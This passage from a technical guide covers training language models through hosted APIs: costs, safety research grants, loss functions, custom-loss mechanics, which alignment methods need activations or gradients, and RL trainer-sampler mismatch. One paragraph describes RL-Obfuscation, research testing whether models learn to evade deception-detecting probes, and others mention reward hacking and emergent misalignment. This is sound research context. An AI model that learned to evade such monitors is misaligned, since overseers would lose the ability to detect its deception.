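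Prices for GPT-OSS-120B rose much more steeply than the average. Its sample rate went from $0.44 to $0.84 and its train rate from $0.52 to $0.737. Sampling and training in the 100-step RL example would have cost $109 before the change and $177 after. A group that applied for funding in the spring with a budget for ten such runs could have afforded only six in the autumn.

Some prices later fell. In October 2026 Thinking Machines Lab said it was passing on efficiency gains to customers as price cuts, but gave no amounts. The sample rate for Qwen3.5-9B, which Huynh listed at $1.995 from 17 July, had fallen to $0.807 by November. Its train rate had not changed, nor had the sample and train rates for Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Several Nvidia Nemotron models had a temporary 50% discount, so an experiment planned around one of them needs a budget that can cover the full price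 once the discount ends.

### Credits and research grants

Grants can cover the token costs of a small project. About a month after Tinker's launch, Thinking Machines Lab announced research grants starting at $5,000 for academic and non-profit work and for open-source software that uses the service. It accepts applications at any time and aims to reply within a week. At the November 2026 rates, $5,000 would cover 27 of the GPT-OSS-120B runs with 1,000-token answers. Teachers can apply for $250 of credit per student, enough for one such run and some smaller exercises. Huynh mentions a $150 credit for new Tinker users. Beam offers new accounts $30 of credit a month, which would pay for 23 hours on an A100 at its July price.

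Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, from August 2026, describes a larger programme specifically for safety research on open-weight models, with grants of up to $50,000 in credits. Suggested topics include emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended. The company also wants to know whether small, cheap runs can predict the results of expensive ones. A $50,000 grant would pay for about 270 of the RL runs on GPT-OSS-120B or seven on Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

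Under Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), grant credits expire after twelve months, and recipients can use them only for the project they proposed. The credits don't cover salaries or overhead (the share of a grant that many universities take for administration). If a university requires overhead, the researcher has to obtain a waiver, pay it from other funds or withdraw. Government employees cannot apply unless they work for an accredited academic institution. The company doesn't promise to keep proposals private, so applicants should leave confidential ideas out of them.

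The recipient must use an open licence, normally Creative Commons Attribution, for anything they publish from the project, which suits most academic work. The recipient also gives the company a permanent licence to use the results for any legal purpose, including training its own models.

Before publishing work that uses or builds on materials Thinking Machines Lab provides, or that mentions the company, grant recipients must send it a copy and wait for written permission. A paper that describes its methods properly will name Tinker, so the rule applies to nearly every paper the grant supports. The company encourages recipients to publish, but the terms set no deadline for its answer and do not limit its reasons for refusing. Approval may be a formality for a study of reward hacking in a Qwen model, but a group that wants to report a serious flaw in Inkling would need permission from the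 model's maker, and might prefer to pay for its own tokens. A separate written agreement can override the standard terms, so an exception is best negotiated before accepting the credits.

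## Which training objectives can be run, and which cannot?

A training-loop API can train a model on any loss that the researcher can write as a differentiable function of logprobs. This includes SFT, the common forms of RL, preference training and many penalties invented for a single experiment. The API cannot run methods that act on the model's activations or on the gradients themselves, including several well-known alignment techniques.

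### Built-in losses

The provider's ready-made losses are the fastest option because they take only one call to `forward_backward`. Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions* lists seven for Tinker: cross-entropy, importance sampling, PPO, CISPO, DRO, GSPO and StableReinforce. Three of them cover most experiments. Let pₜ be the probability the trainer now gives to token t, qₜ the probability the sampler gave it during generation, rₜ the ratio pₜ/qₜ, wₜ the token's weight and Aₜ its advantage. Then

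cross-entropy: L = −Σ wₜ log pₜ

importance sampling: L = −Σ rₜ Aₜ

PPO: L = −Σ min(rₜ Aₜ, clip(rₜ, 0.8, 1.2) Aₜ)

Supervised fine-tuning uses a cross-entropy loss. The basic reinforcement learning loss is importance sampling, which uses a ratio to correct for differences between the model that generated the rollouts and the model being trained. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also clips that ratio to within 0.2 of 1. Older documentation describes this range as fixed, but researchers can now set both ends.

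Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 202* uses a small example to show how the losses differ. The example pairs the prompt "The capital of France is" with the two-token answer " Paris.", an invented sampler logprob of −1.5 for each answer token (a probability of 0.22), and an advantage of +1. The published outputs imply that the model gave the two tokens probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.45, so the ratios of model probability to sampler probability are 3.08 and 2.02.

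| Loss | Published value | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.17 | 0.37 + 0.80 |
| Importance sampling | −5.10 | −(3.08 + 2.02) |
| PPO | −2.40 | −(1.2 + 1.2) |
| CISPO, ratio capped at 1.2 | 1.41 | 1.2 × (0.37 + 0.80) |

Both ratios exceed PPO's upper limit, so the PPO loss is constant here and neither token contributes a gradient. CISPO also caps the ratio, but uses the capped value as a fixed multiplier on the token's logprob, so both tokens still contribute. The tutorial gives 0.8 and 1.2 as the default limits for both PPO and CISPO. Thinking Machines' newer *CISPO* gives the CISPO defaults as 0.0 and 4.0, which would change the result in the table to 2.76. A paper that reports "CISPO with default settings" therefore needs to state the limits it used.

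DRO suits rollouts from an older model or a fixed dataset. Thinking Machines' *DRO* gives the objective to maximise as log pₜ · Aₜ − ½β(log rₜ)², so the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the sampler's logprob. StableReinforce, still in alpha, is for runs in which the trainer's and sampler's outputs differ. It needs extra information, which the script must have the sampler record.

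GRPO is not on Tinker's list because the part that distinguishes it, comparing each rollout with its siblings, happens in the researcher's script. Fireworks AI does offer it by name. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes three methods for its managed RL jobs and its published RL script:

| Method | Allowed ratio | KL penalty | Ratio calculated for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (default) | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.001 | each token |
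| DAPO | 0.8 to 1.28 | none | each token |
| GSPO-token | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | none | the whole answer |

DAPO's higher upper limit lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster. GSPO's range is very narrow because it applies to the geometric mean of the token ratios. Over a 1,000-token answer, a mean of 1.0004 corresponds to a 49% rise in the probability of the whole answer.

Losses with the same name can also weight tokens differently. Tinker sums the loss over all the tokens in an answer, so a 1,000-token answer affects the update ten times as much as a 100-token answer with the same advantage. Other RL software often averages instead. To copy a recipe that averages within each answer, the researcher can divide each advantage by the answer's length. Fireworks AI can do some of the averaging on the server, and warns customers not to repeat it in their own code.

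Other providers support different losses. Baseten's *Loss functions* lists several RL losses and a built-in DPO loss, which is in beta, but not every model supports every loss. For example, the long-context configuration of GLM 5.3 supports neither cross-entropy nor DPO. Together AI's *Loss Functions* lists three losses for xorl, the company's open-source trainer. HPC-AI's reference lists no function for custom losses, so a researcher who needs one should check whether it is supported before moving a script there.

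### How a custom loss works

When no built-in loss fits, the researcher writes a Python function that takes logprobs and returns a single number. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how Tinker trains on that function without ever receiving it:

1. The script sends the tokens to the provider.
2. The trainer runs the model forward and returns the logprob of every target token.
3. On the researcher's machine, the function computes the loss, and PyTorch computes its derivative with respect to each logprob.
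4. The script sends those derivatives back as token weights.
5. The trainer runs an ordinary weighted cross-entropy with these weights and computes the gradient for the adapter.

The gradient is exact. Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the logprob of token i, where θ stands for all the trainable parameters, and let the custom loss be f(ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ). By the chain rule,

∇f = Σ gᵢ ∇ℓᵢ, where gᵢ = ∂f/∂ℓᵢ

The researcher's machine has the loss function f and the logprobs ℓᵢ, so it can compute every derivative gᵢ = ∂f/∂ℓᵢ. Only the provider can compute ∇ℓᵢ, which requires a backward pass through the model. Setting each weight wᵢ in the cross-entropy loss −Σ wᵢℓᵢ to −gᵢ turns the loss into Σ gᵢℓᵢ. Because the gᵢ are fixed numbers, the gradient of this loss is Σ gᵢ∇ℓᵢ, which is also the gradient of f.

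For a case with numbers, take two tokens with logprobs of −1 and −3, and let the loss be the sum of their squares, 1 + 9 = 10. The derivative of ℓ² is 2ℓ, so g₁ = −2 and g₂ = −6, and the script sends weights of 2 and 6. Suppose that raising one of the model's parameters by a tiny amount raises ℓ₁ at a rate of 0.3 and lowers ℓ₂ at a rate of 0.2. The gradient for that parameter is

(−2)(0.3) + (−6)(−0.2) = 0.6

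A direct check gives the same result. Raising the parameter by 0.001 moves the logprobs to −0.9997 and −3.0002, and the sum of squares rises from 10 to 10.0006. The substitute loss starts at 2 + 18 = 20, but it also rises by 0.0006. The two losses change at the same rate only at the current weights, so the script has to repeat the whole exchange at every step.

A custom loss on Tinker needs an extra forward pass, which raises the computation to 1.5 times that of a built-in loss. This matches the operation count for LoRA, where a second forward pass raises the total from about four operations per parameter to six. A step can take up to three times as long, because the script must wait for the first response before sending the second request and so misses cycles on Tinker's shared machines.

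The extra forward pass probably doubles the training charge, because it costs as much per token as the `forward_backward` that follows it. On that basis, the 1.64-million-token supervised run on Qwen3-8B would cost $1.44 instead of $0.72, and training in the GPT-OSS-120B example with 1,000-token answers would cost $181 instead of $91. A researcher can check this by running one batch and looking at the account's usage. On dedicated hardware, the researcher pays for the extra time instead.

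Some losses that look custom don't need the extra pass. If the derivative for each token is known in advance, the researcher can supply it as a weight to the built-in cross-entropy. For instance, a researcher can train a model towards one set of answers and away from another just by giving the first set positive weights and the second set negative weights.

### What a function of logprobs can express

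The function can use anything else the researcher has, such as rewards, judge scores or another model's logprobs, as long as these enter as fixed numbers. It can also compare several sequences in the same call.

DPO compares two. For a chosen answer and a rejected answer to the same prompt, it measures how much more the model has come to favour the chosen one than a frozen reference model does:

m = (log p(chosen) − log p_ref(chosen)) − (log p(rejected) − log p_ref(rejected))

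The loss is −log σ(βm), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is often 0.1. The researcher can collect the reference logprobs once, before training starts, and then use a function like this:

```python
def dpo_loss(data, logprobs):
    chosen = (logprobs[0] * mask_chosen).sum() - ref_chosen
    rejected = (logprobs[1] * mask_rejected).sum() - ref_rejected
    loss = -logsigmoid(0.1 * (chosen - rejected))
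    return loss, {"dpo": loss.item()}
```

At the start the model and the reference are identical, so m is 0 and the loss is log 2 (about 0.693). Baseten suggests checking for this initial value. The script initially sends back a weight of 0.05 for each token of the chosen answer and −0.05 for each token of the rejected one. When m reaches 20, the weights have shrunk to ±0.012 and the pair has little further effect.

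The "DPO-style" example in *Tutorial 202* omits the reference model, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose every token has a logprob of −1 and the rejected answer is 50 tokens longer than the chosen one. Without the reference terms, m starts at 50, the weights start at 0.0007, and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. A researcher copying that example should add the reference terms.

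A KL penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference model by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A simple estimate of it is the average of ℓ − ℓ_ref over tokens that the trained model generated, where ℓ and ℓ_ref are a token's log-probabilities under the trained and reference models. Fireworks AI publishes an example that adds β(ℓ − ℓ_ref) to the loss for every answer token. But ℓ_ref is a constant, so the derivative of that term with respect to ℓ is β whatever the value of ℓ_ref. The term therefore changes the reported loss but does not pull the model back towards the reference. For fresh rollouts, its effects on different tokens cancel out on average.

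The researcher can correct this in two simple ways. The first is to add ½β(ℓ − ℓ_ref)² instead, which has the derivative β(ℓ − ℓ_ref). This lowers the token's probability when the trained model gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and raises it when the trained model gives it a lower one. The second is to subtract the penalty from the reward, as Thinking Machines Lab does with a ready-made function it provides. The lab also notes that two 2025 papers found the separate KL term in the original GRPO method mathematically inconsistent.

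A loss can also involve tokens that don't appear in the text. Tinker accepts several target tokens for one position and returns the logprob of each. Suppose a model answering a multiple-choice question gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05, and spreads the other half over words that might begin a sentence. If B is correct, ordinary cross-entropy is −log 0.30 = 1.20. A custom loss can first divide B's probability by the total for the four letters, which gives 0.6 and a loss of −log 0.6 = 0.51. The derivatives of this loss with respect to the logprobs are −0.4 for B, 0.2 for A and 0.1 each for C and D. These sum to zero, so training shifts the balance among the letters without directly encouraging the model to answer with a letter. The same approach can train a model to report a calibrated probability of "yes" against "no".

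The loss has to change smoothly with the logprobs. A count of correct answers or a judge's verdict on a rollout does not change smoothly with them, so it has to be used as a reward in RL. Under Baseten's own rules, the loss must also depend on every logprob tensor in the batch, and rollouts for a custom loss should be sampled at temperature 1 with no cut-off on unlikely tokens.

### Objectives that need activations

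Several alignment methods train on activations directly, which custom losses on Tinker and Baseten don't support. On both services, a custom loss can take only logprobs as input. The user's script receives the logprobs and sends back derivatives with respect to them. A penalty on activations would need the activations themselves and a way to start the backward pass from a layer inside the model.

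*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024) introduced one such method, representation rerouting, to stop a model from completing harmful answers even when a user has tricked it into starting one. For harmful text, the loss is the cosine similarity between the activations of the model in training and those of the original model, with negative values set to zero. For ordinary text, the loss is the distance between the two sets of activations. Training thus disrupts the model's internal state on harmful text and preserves it on ordinary text. The closest substitute that needs only logprobs is to train the model to break off and refuse partway through harmful answers. This teaches a particular response to the training examples and may be less robust to new attacks.

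In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan, Gopal and colleagues removed hazardous knowledge with a related loss, representation misdirection for unlearning, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction. A hosted service can instead run gradient ascent, an older method that lowers the probability of hazardous text. Because a logprob has no lower bound, gradient ascent can wreck the model. Negative preference optimisation, from Zhang, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), limits this damage by comparing the model with a reference, much as DPO does, and a hosted service can run it as a custom loss. Both substitutes target what the model writes, so the knowledge may survive in its activations.

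Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to a model's activations that make it misbehave, then trains the model to behave well despite them (Sheshadri, Ewart, Guo and colleagues, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024). This requires the gradient with respect to the activations and a way to change the activations during the forward pass. On a hosted service, the researcher can instead search for adversarial prompts and train on those, but searching over text is slower and can miss bad behaviour that none of the tested prompts trigger.

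A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, for example to detect deception. A penalty based on a probe can be run as an RL reward, but not as a loss that passes a gradient through the probe into the model. In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner put the probe's score into the reward to test whether models learn to evade the probe. Because a reward is just a number, the researcher can compute it outside the service, but this requires a GPU that can run the model and a download of the new adapter after each update. For Qwen3-8B at rank 32, a 100-step run would mean downloading about 17 gigabytes. A researcher without a GPU would have to replace the probe with a classifier that reads the text, which would not test whether models learn to evade a probe.

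Hosted services also provide no way to add a steering vector during the forward pass. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a trait such as flattery, and adding it to the activations strengthens the trait. Chen, Arditi, Sleight and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), added the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. Because the vector already supplied the trait, training shifted the weights less towards it. Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a substitute that needs only text: the researcher includes a prompt asking for the trait in the training data and leaves it out at test time. This works only for traits that a prompt can bring out, and the researcher can't adjust its strength as finely.

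### Distillation from a full vocabulary

In distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities of a teacher model. The fullest version compares the two models on every token in the vocabulary at each position, by minimising

Σᵥ p_teacher(v) log(p_teacher(v) / p_student(v))

Shenfeld and colleagues train this way in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), where teacher and student start as the same model but only the teacher's prompt contains the right answer. The vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so at four bytes per logprob, the full set takes up 600 kilobytes per position, or 61 terabytes for the 102.4 million tokens generated in the 1,000-token RL example. Tinker does not return logprobs for the whole vocabulary, according to Thinking Machines' *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*.

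The usual approximation keeps only the teacher's K most likely tokens at each position, with K typically 20. This cuts the 61 terabytes to about 16 gigabytes. Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* explains that the script rescales the teacher's K probabilities so they add up to 1, then passes them as weights to the built-in loss, which accepts K target tokens per position.

This approximation gives zero probability to every token outside the teacher's top 20. If those 20 hold 98% of the teacher's probability, the teacher sampled at temperature 1 would pick one of the other tokens about 20 times in a 1,000-token answer, while a student that matched the rescaled target perfectly would never pick one. This could matter in a study of rare behaviours, or of how traits pass from teacher to student.

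Thinking Machines tested the approximation with the paper's code on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using full-parameter training. On a tool-use task, distillation on the full vocabulary scored 68.04% with a teacher that slowly followed the student and 67.01% with a fixed teacher. Distillation on the top 20 tokens scored 68.04% and 69.07%, respectively. The company concludes that the two methods match, but the scores are all multiples of 1/97, so the test probably had 97 questions. In that case, one question is worth about one point, and the standard error is nearly five points. Plain SFT scored 65.98%, so the test couldn't separate distillation from SFT either. The test rules out a large loss of accuracy on this task but provides little evidence about the effect of leaving out tokens outside the top 20.

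Another approximation uses RL. The student generates an answer, and each token earns a reward of log p_teacher − log p_student. Averaged over many samples, this reward equals the negative of the reverse KL divergence, which compares the same two distributions but weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. The method needs only the logprob of each token the student chose. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* reports using it to match a result from Alibaba's Qwen team on reasoning benchmarks at a fraction of the cost of RL. *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, a guide from the open-source RL library verl, describes both this version and one that uses the full distribution. The sampled version is noisier and can't teach the student about tokens it never tries.

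### Objectives that need the gradients themselves

Gradients stay on the provider's machines. Researchers can apply them by calling `optim_step`, but cannot edit them, differentiate them again, or move them to another set of weights.

This blocks training for tamper resistance, which tries to make a model's safeguards survive further fine-tuning by an attacker. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi, Phan et al., 2024) simulates such an attack on a copy of the model, measures how well the safeguard held up, and uses the result to improve the original. An exact calculation would differentiate through every step of the attack, which involves second derivatives. The paper avoids those by computing the gradient at the attacked weights and applying it to the weights from before the attack. None of Tinker's documented functions can apply a gradient this way. Researchers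 can still use a hosted service to test a tamper-resistant model made elsewhere, because the attack itself is ordinary fine-tuning.

Influence functions estimate how much a single training example contributed to something the model does. Grosse, Bae, Anil and colleagues, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters. If f is the behaviour of interest and L(z) the loss on example z, the estimate is

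−∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Even for the 87 million parameters of a Qwen3-8B adapter, H would have more than seven thousand trillion entries, so the paper approximates it. The method also needs a separate gradient for each example, and Tinker's functions add the gradients of a batch together and keep them on the server.

A crude substitute is to start from a saved checkpoint, take one small training step on a single example, and measure how the logprob of interest changes. With plain gradient descent, that change would be proportional, to first order, to ∇f · ∇L(z), which is the formula without H. AdamW distorts the comparison because it divides each gradient entry by its own size. If the service accepts a large enough eps, a constant that AdamW adds to the divisor, the rescaling becomes nearly uniform. The researcher would have to reload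 the checkpoint for every example, so this is practical for a few hundred examples but not for a whole dataset. Ignoring H also exaggerates the influence of examples with large gradients.

Gradient masking controls which parts of a model each example may change. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler, Wybitul and colleagues confined the learning from chosen data to one region of a network, then removed an unwanted ability by deleting that region. This requires changing the backward pass, which hosted services do not allow. Loss weights can mask tokens, and Tinker's adapter settings can leave whole types of layer untrained, but those settings apply to every example in the run.

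### Changes to the architecture

The provider's software determines what the model computes, so researchers can't add or replace parts of the model. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) fine-tuned models with an extra component at each layer that forces the activations into combinations of a small set of fixed vectors, which are easier to interpret. Researchers can't use this method on these services, even with full-parameter training.

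The same restriction affects reward models, a more common tool. A reward model usually has an extra output, trained from scratch, that turns the last layer's activations into a score. On a hosted service, the researcher can instead ask the model whether an answer is good and use the logprob of "yes" minus the logprob of "no" as the score. A custom loss can then train this score on pairs of answers. The wording of the question may affect the results, so it's worth testing more than one wording.

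### Optimiser and adapter settings

Tinker leaves most optimiser settings to the researcher. Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.AdamParams* lists the learning rate, the two constants that control the running averages, eps, weight decay, and a maximum size for the gradient. The researcher's script sends these settings with every `optim_step`, so it can follow any learning-rate schedule.

Since late 2026, Tinker has also offered Dimuon, Thinking Machines' own optimiser for LoRA. In the company's tests, Dimuon reached a lower loss than AdamW in fewer steps of SFT and did about as well in RL. It needs a learning rate 10 to 100 times higher than AdamW's, and the researcher has to choose the optimiser when creating the run. AdamW is safer for replicating earlier work because most published recipes use it.

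Tinker gives less control over the adapter. Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.LoraConfig* lets researchers choose the rank, the random seed for the starting weights, and whether to adapt the attention layers, the MLP layers (which process each token separately) and the final layer that produces token scores. Thinking Machines Lab advises adapting all the weight matrices, because attention-only adapters do worse even with the same number of trainable parameters. It also finds that LoRA sometimes handles large batches less well than full-parameter training, and that a higher rank does not help with this.

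The list does not include the scaling constant α or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the adapter during training. *Is Attention Enough?*, a study that fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on maths problems through Tinker, also found no setting for either in version 0.18.2 of the software. If a published recipe uses a different α, the researcher can partly compensate by changing the learning rate.

The researcher also cannot choose which individual layers to train. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced broad misbehaviour with a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix, which made the change unusually easy to study. Tinker allows a low rank but has no setting that restricts training to one matrix.

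Of the three main providers, only Fireworks AI and Together AI sell full-parameter training. Fireworks AI customers can combine it with custom losses on dedicated hardware. Together AI's *Fine-tuning pricing* lists a separate per-token price for it in managed jobs. Full-parameter training removes the limits of LoRA but does not provide activations or editable gradients, so it doesn't make any of the blocked methods possible.

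### Objectives by feasibility

| Objective | Can it run? | What is missing | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, including negative weights | Yes, built in | – | – |
| RL with importance sampling, PPO, CISPO or DRO | Yes, built in | – | – |
| DPO | Yes, built in or custom | – | – |
| KL penalty against a reference model | Yes, in the reward or a custom loss | – | – |
| Loss over a few candidate tokens | Yes, custom | – | – |
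| Reward model | Approximately | An extra output layer | Logprob of "yes" minus "no" |
| Full-vocabulary distillation | Approximately | Logprobs for all tokens | Top 20 tokens, or sampled reverse KL |
| Probe score as an RL reward | Only with one's own GPU | Activations | A classifier that reads the text |
| Probe penalty with a gradient | No | Activations and their gradients | Probe score as a reward |
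| Representation rerouting | No | Activations and their gradients | Training on refusals partway through an answer |
| Unlearning by misdirection | No | Activations and their gradients | Negative preference optimisation |
| Latent adversarial training | No | Access to the forward pass and activation gradients | Training on hostile prompts |
| Steering vectors during training | No | Access to the forward pass | Inoculation prompting |
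| Tamper-resistance training | No | Gradients that can move between sets of weights | None; attacks can run |
| Influence functions | No | Gradients for each example, second derivatives | One training step per example |
| Gradient masking | No | Control of the backward pass | Leaving out whole types of layer |
| New architecture | No | Control of the model's code | None in general |

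## Does reinforcement learning behave the same on a hosted service?

RL on a hosted service can produce good models. Mantic, a forecasting company, used Tinker to train GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions about world events. Mantic's March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines, *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, reports that the model's score on a forecasting benchmark rose from 38.6 to 45.8, level with the best general models it was tested against.

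But RL, unlike SFT, can be ruined by a trainer-sampler mismatch. The sampler generates the rollouts and a separate trainer learns from them, but the two programs give slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same weights. This also affects people who use standard software on their own GPUs, and the failures described below all come from such software. A provider may have aligned its two programs better than a small group could. The hosted user can measure the mismatch, but cannot eliminate it or trace its cause.

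### Why the same weights give different numbers

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 rounds to 1240. Shuffling a list of eight numbers 10,000 times produced 102 different sums in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

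Thinking Machines found that model outputs vary mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together. On a shared service, batch size depends on what other customers are doing at that moment. A kernel (a GPU program for one operation) may give each core a whole sum when there are many requests, but split one sum across several cores when there are few. This changes the order of addition, which can change the result. Thinking Machines also tested the common explanation that outputs vary because a GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order. It multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit.

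To measure the effect, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 1,000 times. The temperature was 0, so the model always chose its most probable token. The 1,000 answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

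With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. But these kernels were slower. On one GPU running Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved version of the new kernels.

Others soon extended this work to whole training runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports two RL runs on Qwen3-8B with identical curves. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an open-source set-up in which the trainer and sampler produce bitwise identical results on Qwen3 1.7B. Both methods require control of the software on the GPUs.

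Precision is another source of mismatch. Samplers often store weights in 8 bits to save time and memory, while trainers usually work in 16 or 32. MoE models add a further problem because each layer sends each token through only a few experts (blocks of parameters). If two experts have nearly equal scores, a rounding error can change which one is used. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of the sampler and trainer. The differences were small and consistent with rounding in a dense model. Most were also small in an MoE model, but a few were very large, and these became more common as the two programs chose different experts in more layers.

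### From a small gap to a large ratio

The importance ratio for a token is r = p/q = exp(log p − log q), where p is the token's probability under the trainer and q is its probability under the sampler. A logprob gap of 0.002 gives a ratio of 1.002, which is harmless for one token. The ratio for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, so the logprob gaps add up, and their total depends heavily on whether they have a consistent direction. If the trainer's logprob is 0.002 higher than the sampler's for every token in a 1,000-token answer, the total is 2 and the ratio is e², or about 7.4. If the directions are random and independent, the total is typically only about 0.06, which changes the ratio by about 6%.

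The same numerical disturbance also affects uncertain tokens more. Yu and colleagues express it as a shift ε in the token's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and show that

r = p + (1 − p)exp(ε)

With ε = 0.2, the ratio is 1.002 for a token to which the trainer gives probability 0.99, and 1.20 for a token with probability 0.1. A model tries new behavior through rare tokens, so the mismatch is largest where an alignment researcher may be looking for the first signs of an exploit.

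### How the mismatch damages training

If the sampler and trainer assign different probabilities to a token, clipping can discard it before the first update. For example, if the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.125, the ratio is already 1.25. That exceeds PPO's default limit of 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient if its advantage is positive. GSPO, with a clipping range of 0.9997 to 1.0004, is even more sensitive. If its ratio used the sampler's logprobs, a consistent logprob gap of 0.002 per token would put a whole answer outside that range.

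Without correction, the mismatch also biases the gradient. Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* separates the uncorrected policy gradient into two parts:

E_q[R ∇log p] = E_q[(R − R̄) ∇log p] − R̄ ∇KL(q‖p)

R is the reward, R̄ is its average, and E_q is an average over the sampler's outputs. The first part favours answers with above-average rewards. The second part pulls the trainer towards the sampler when the average reward is positive and pushes it away when negative, regardless of which answers were good.

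A two-token example shows the bias. Suppose the trainer gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.50 each, the sampler gives A 0.52 and B 0.48, and both lead to equally good answers with an advantage of 1. Training should not change either probability, but the average gradient for A's score is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02, so A becomes more likely. If the sampler receives the new weights and still overstates A, the next update makes A more likely again. Weighting each token by p/q, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, removes the bias because A then counts for less and B for more.

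In *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, Marek and Ryabinin (2026) call this bias drift and identify it as the main cause of instability. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt doesn't remove it, because partway through an answer the expected advantage is positive if the model is on course for a correct result and negative if it has made a mistake.

Thinking Machines' 2025 post included an RL experiment on maths problems. Without importance weighting, the reward collapsed, with a spike in the loss around step 318. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, and also when the trainer and sampler matched exactly. The post shows one run per condition, so it alone doesn't rule out an unlucky run.

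*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides stronger evidence. It introduced VeXact, a sampler that exactly matches a standard trainer, and compared it with the usual sampler, vLLM, under otherwise identical settings. On the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on held-out maths problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run reached a training reward of 0.753 and a held-out score of 0.534.

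The same paper tested GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B and got similar results across three random seeds. VeXact kept the reward around 0.93. With vLLM, when the trainer recomputed the original logprobs, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to almost zero after step 1,665. When the sampler supplied the logprobs, as on Tinker, the vLLM run's reward fell to about 0.4 without a comparable spike in the loss.

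Another test covered the first ten steps of training on simple maths problems. Each update should have made tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The probability moved in the wrong direction for 17.3% of tokens with vLLM and for none with VeXact.

These failures took hundreds of steps to appear, so a 50-step trial on a hosted service is weak evidence that a 1,000-step run will be stable.

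### Older weights and lower precision

In synchronous RL, the trainer waits for all the rollouts, and the sampler then waits for the new weights. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 RL libraries, notes that one batch of 32,000-token rollouts from a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours, during which the training GPUs do nothing. Asynchronous RL lets the trainer and sampler work at the same time, but some rollouts are then stale, meaning they come from weights that are one or more updates old.

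Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show how to separate staleness from numerical error. The method needs a third logprob, which the trainer computes using the old weights that the sampler used:

log p_new − log q = (log p_new − log p_old) + (log p_old − log q)

The first bracketed term is the policy lag and the second is the numerical discrepancy. In the experiments, the numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant, while the lag grew with each update. The lag also biased the next update, which increased the next lag.

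Each run trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with three runs per setting. One sampler used 8-bit numbers. Another kept the initial weights throughout training, which is far staler than any provider recommends. The table gives test accuracy, which was 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with an up-to-date 16-bit sampler.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
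|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO clipping | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Importance sampling, ratio capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Importance sampling with centring | 46.0% | 32.0% |

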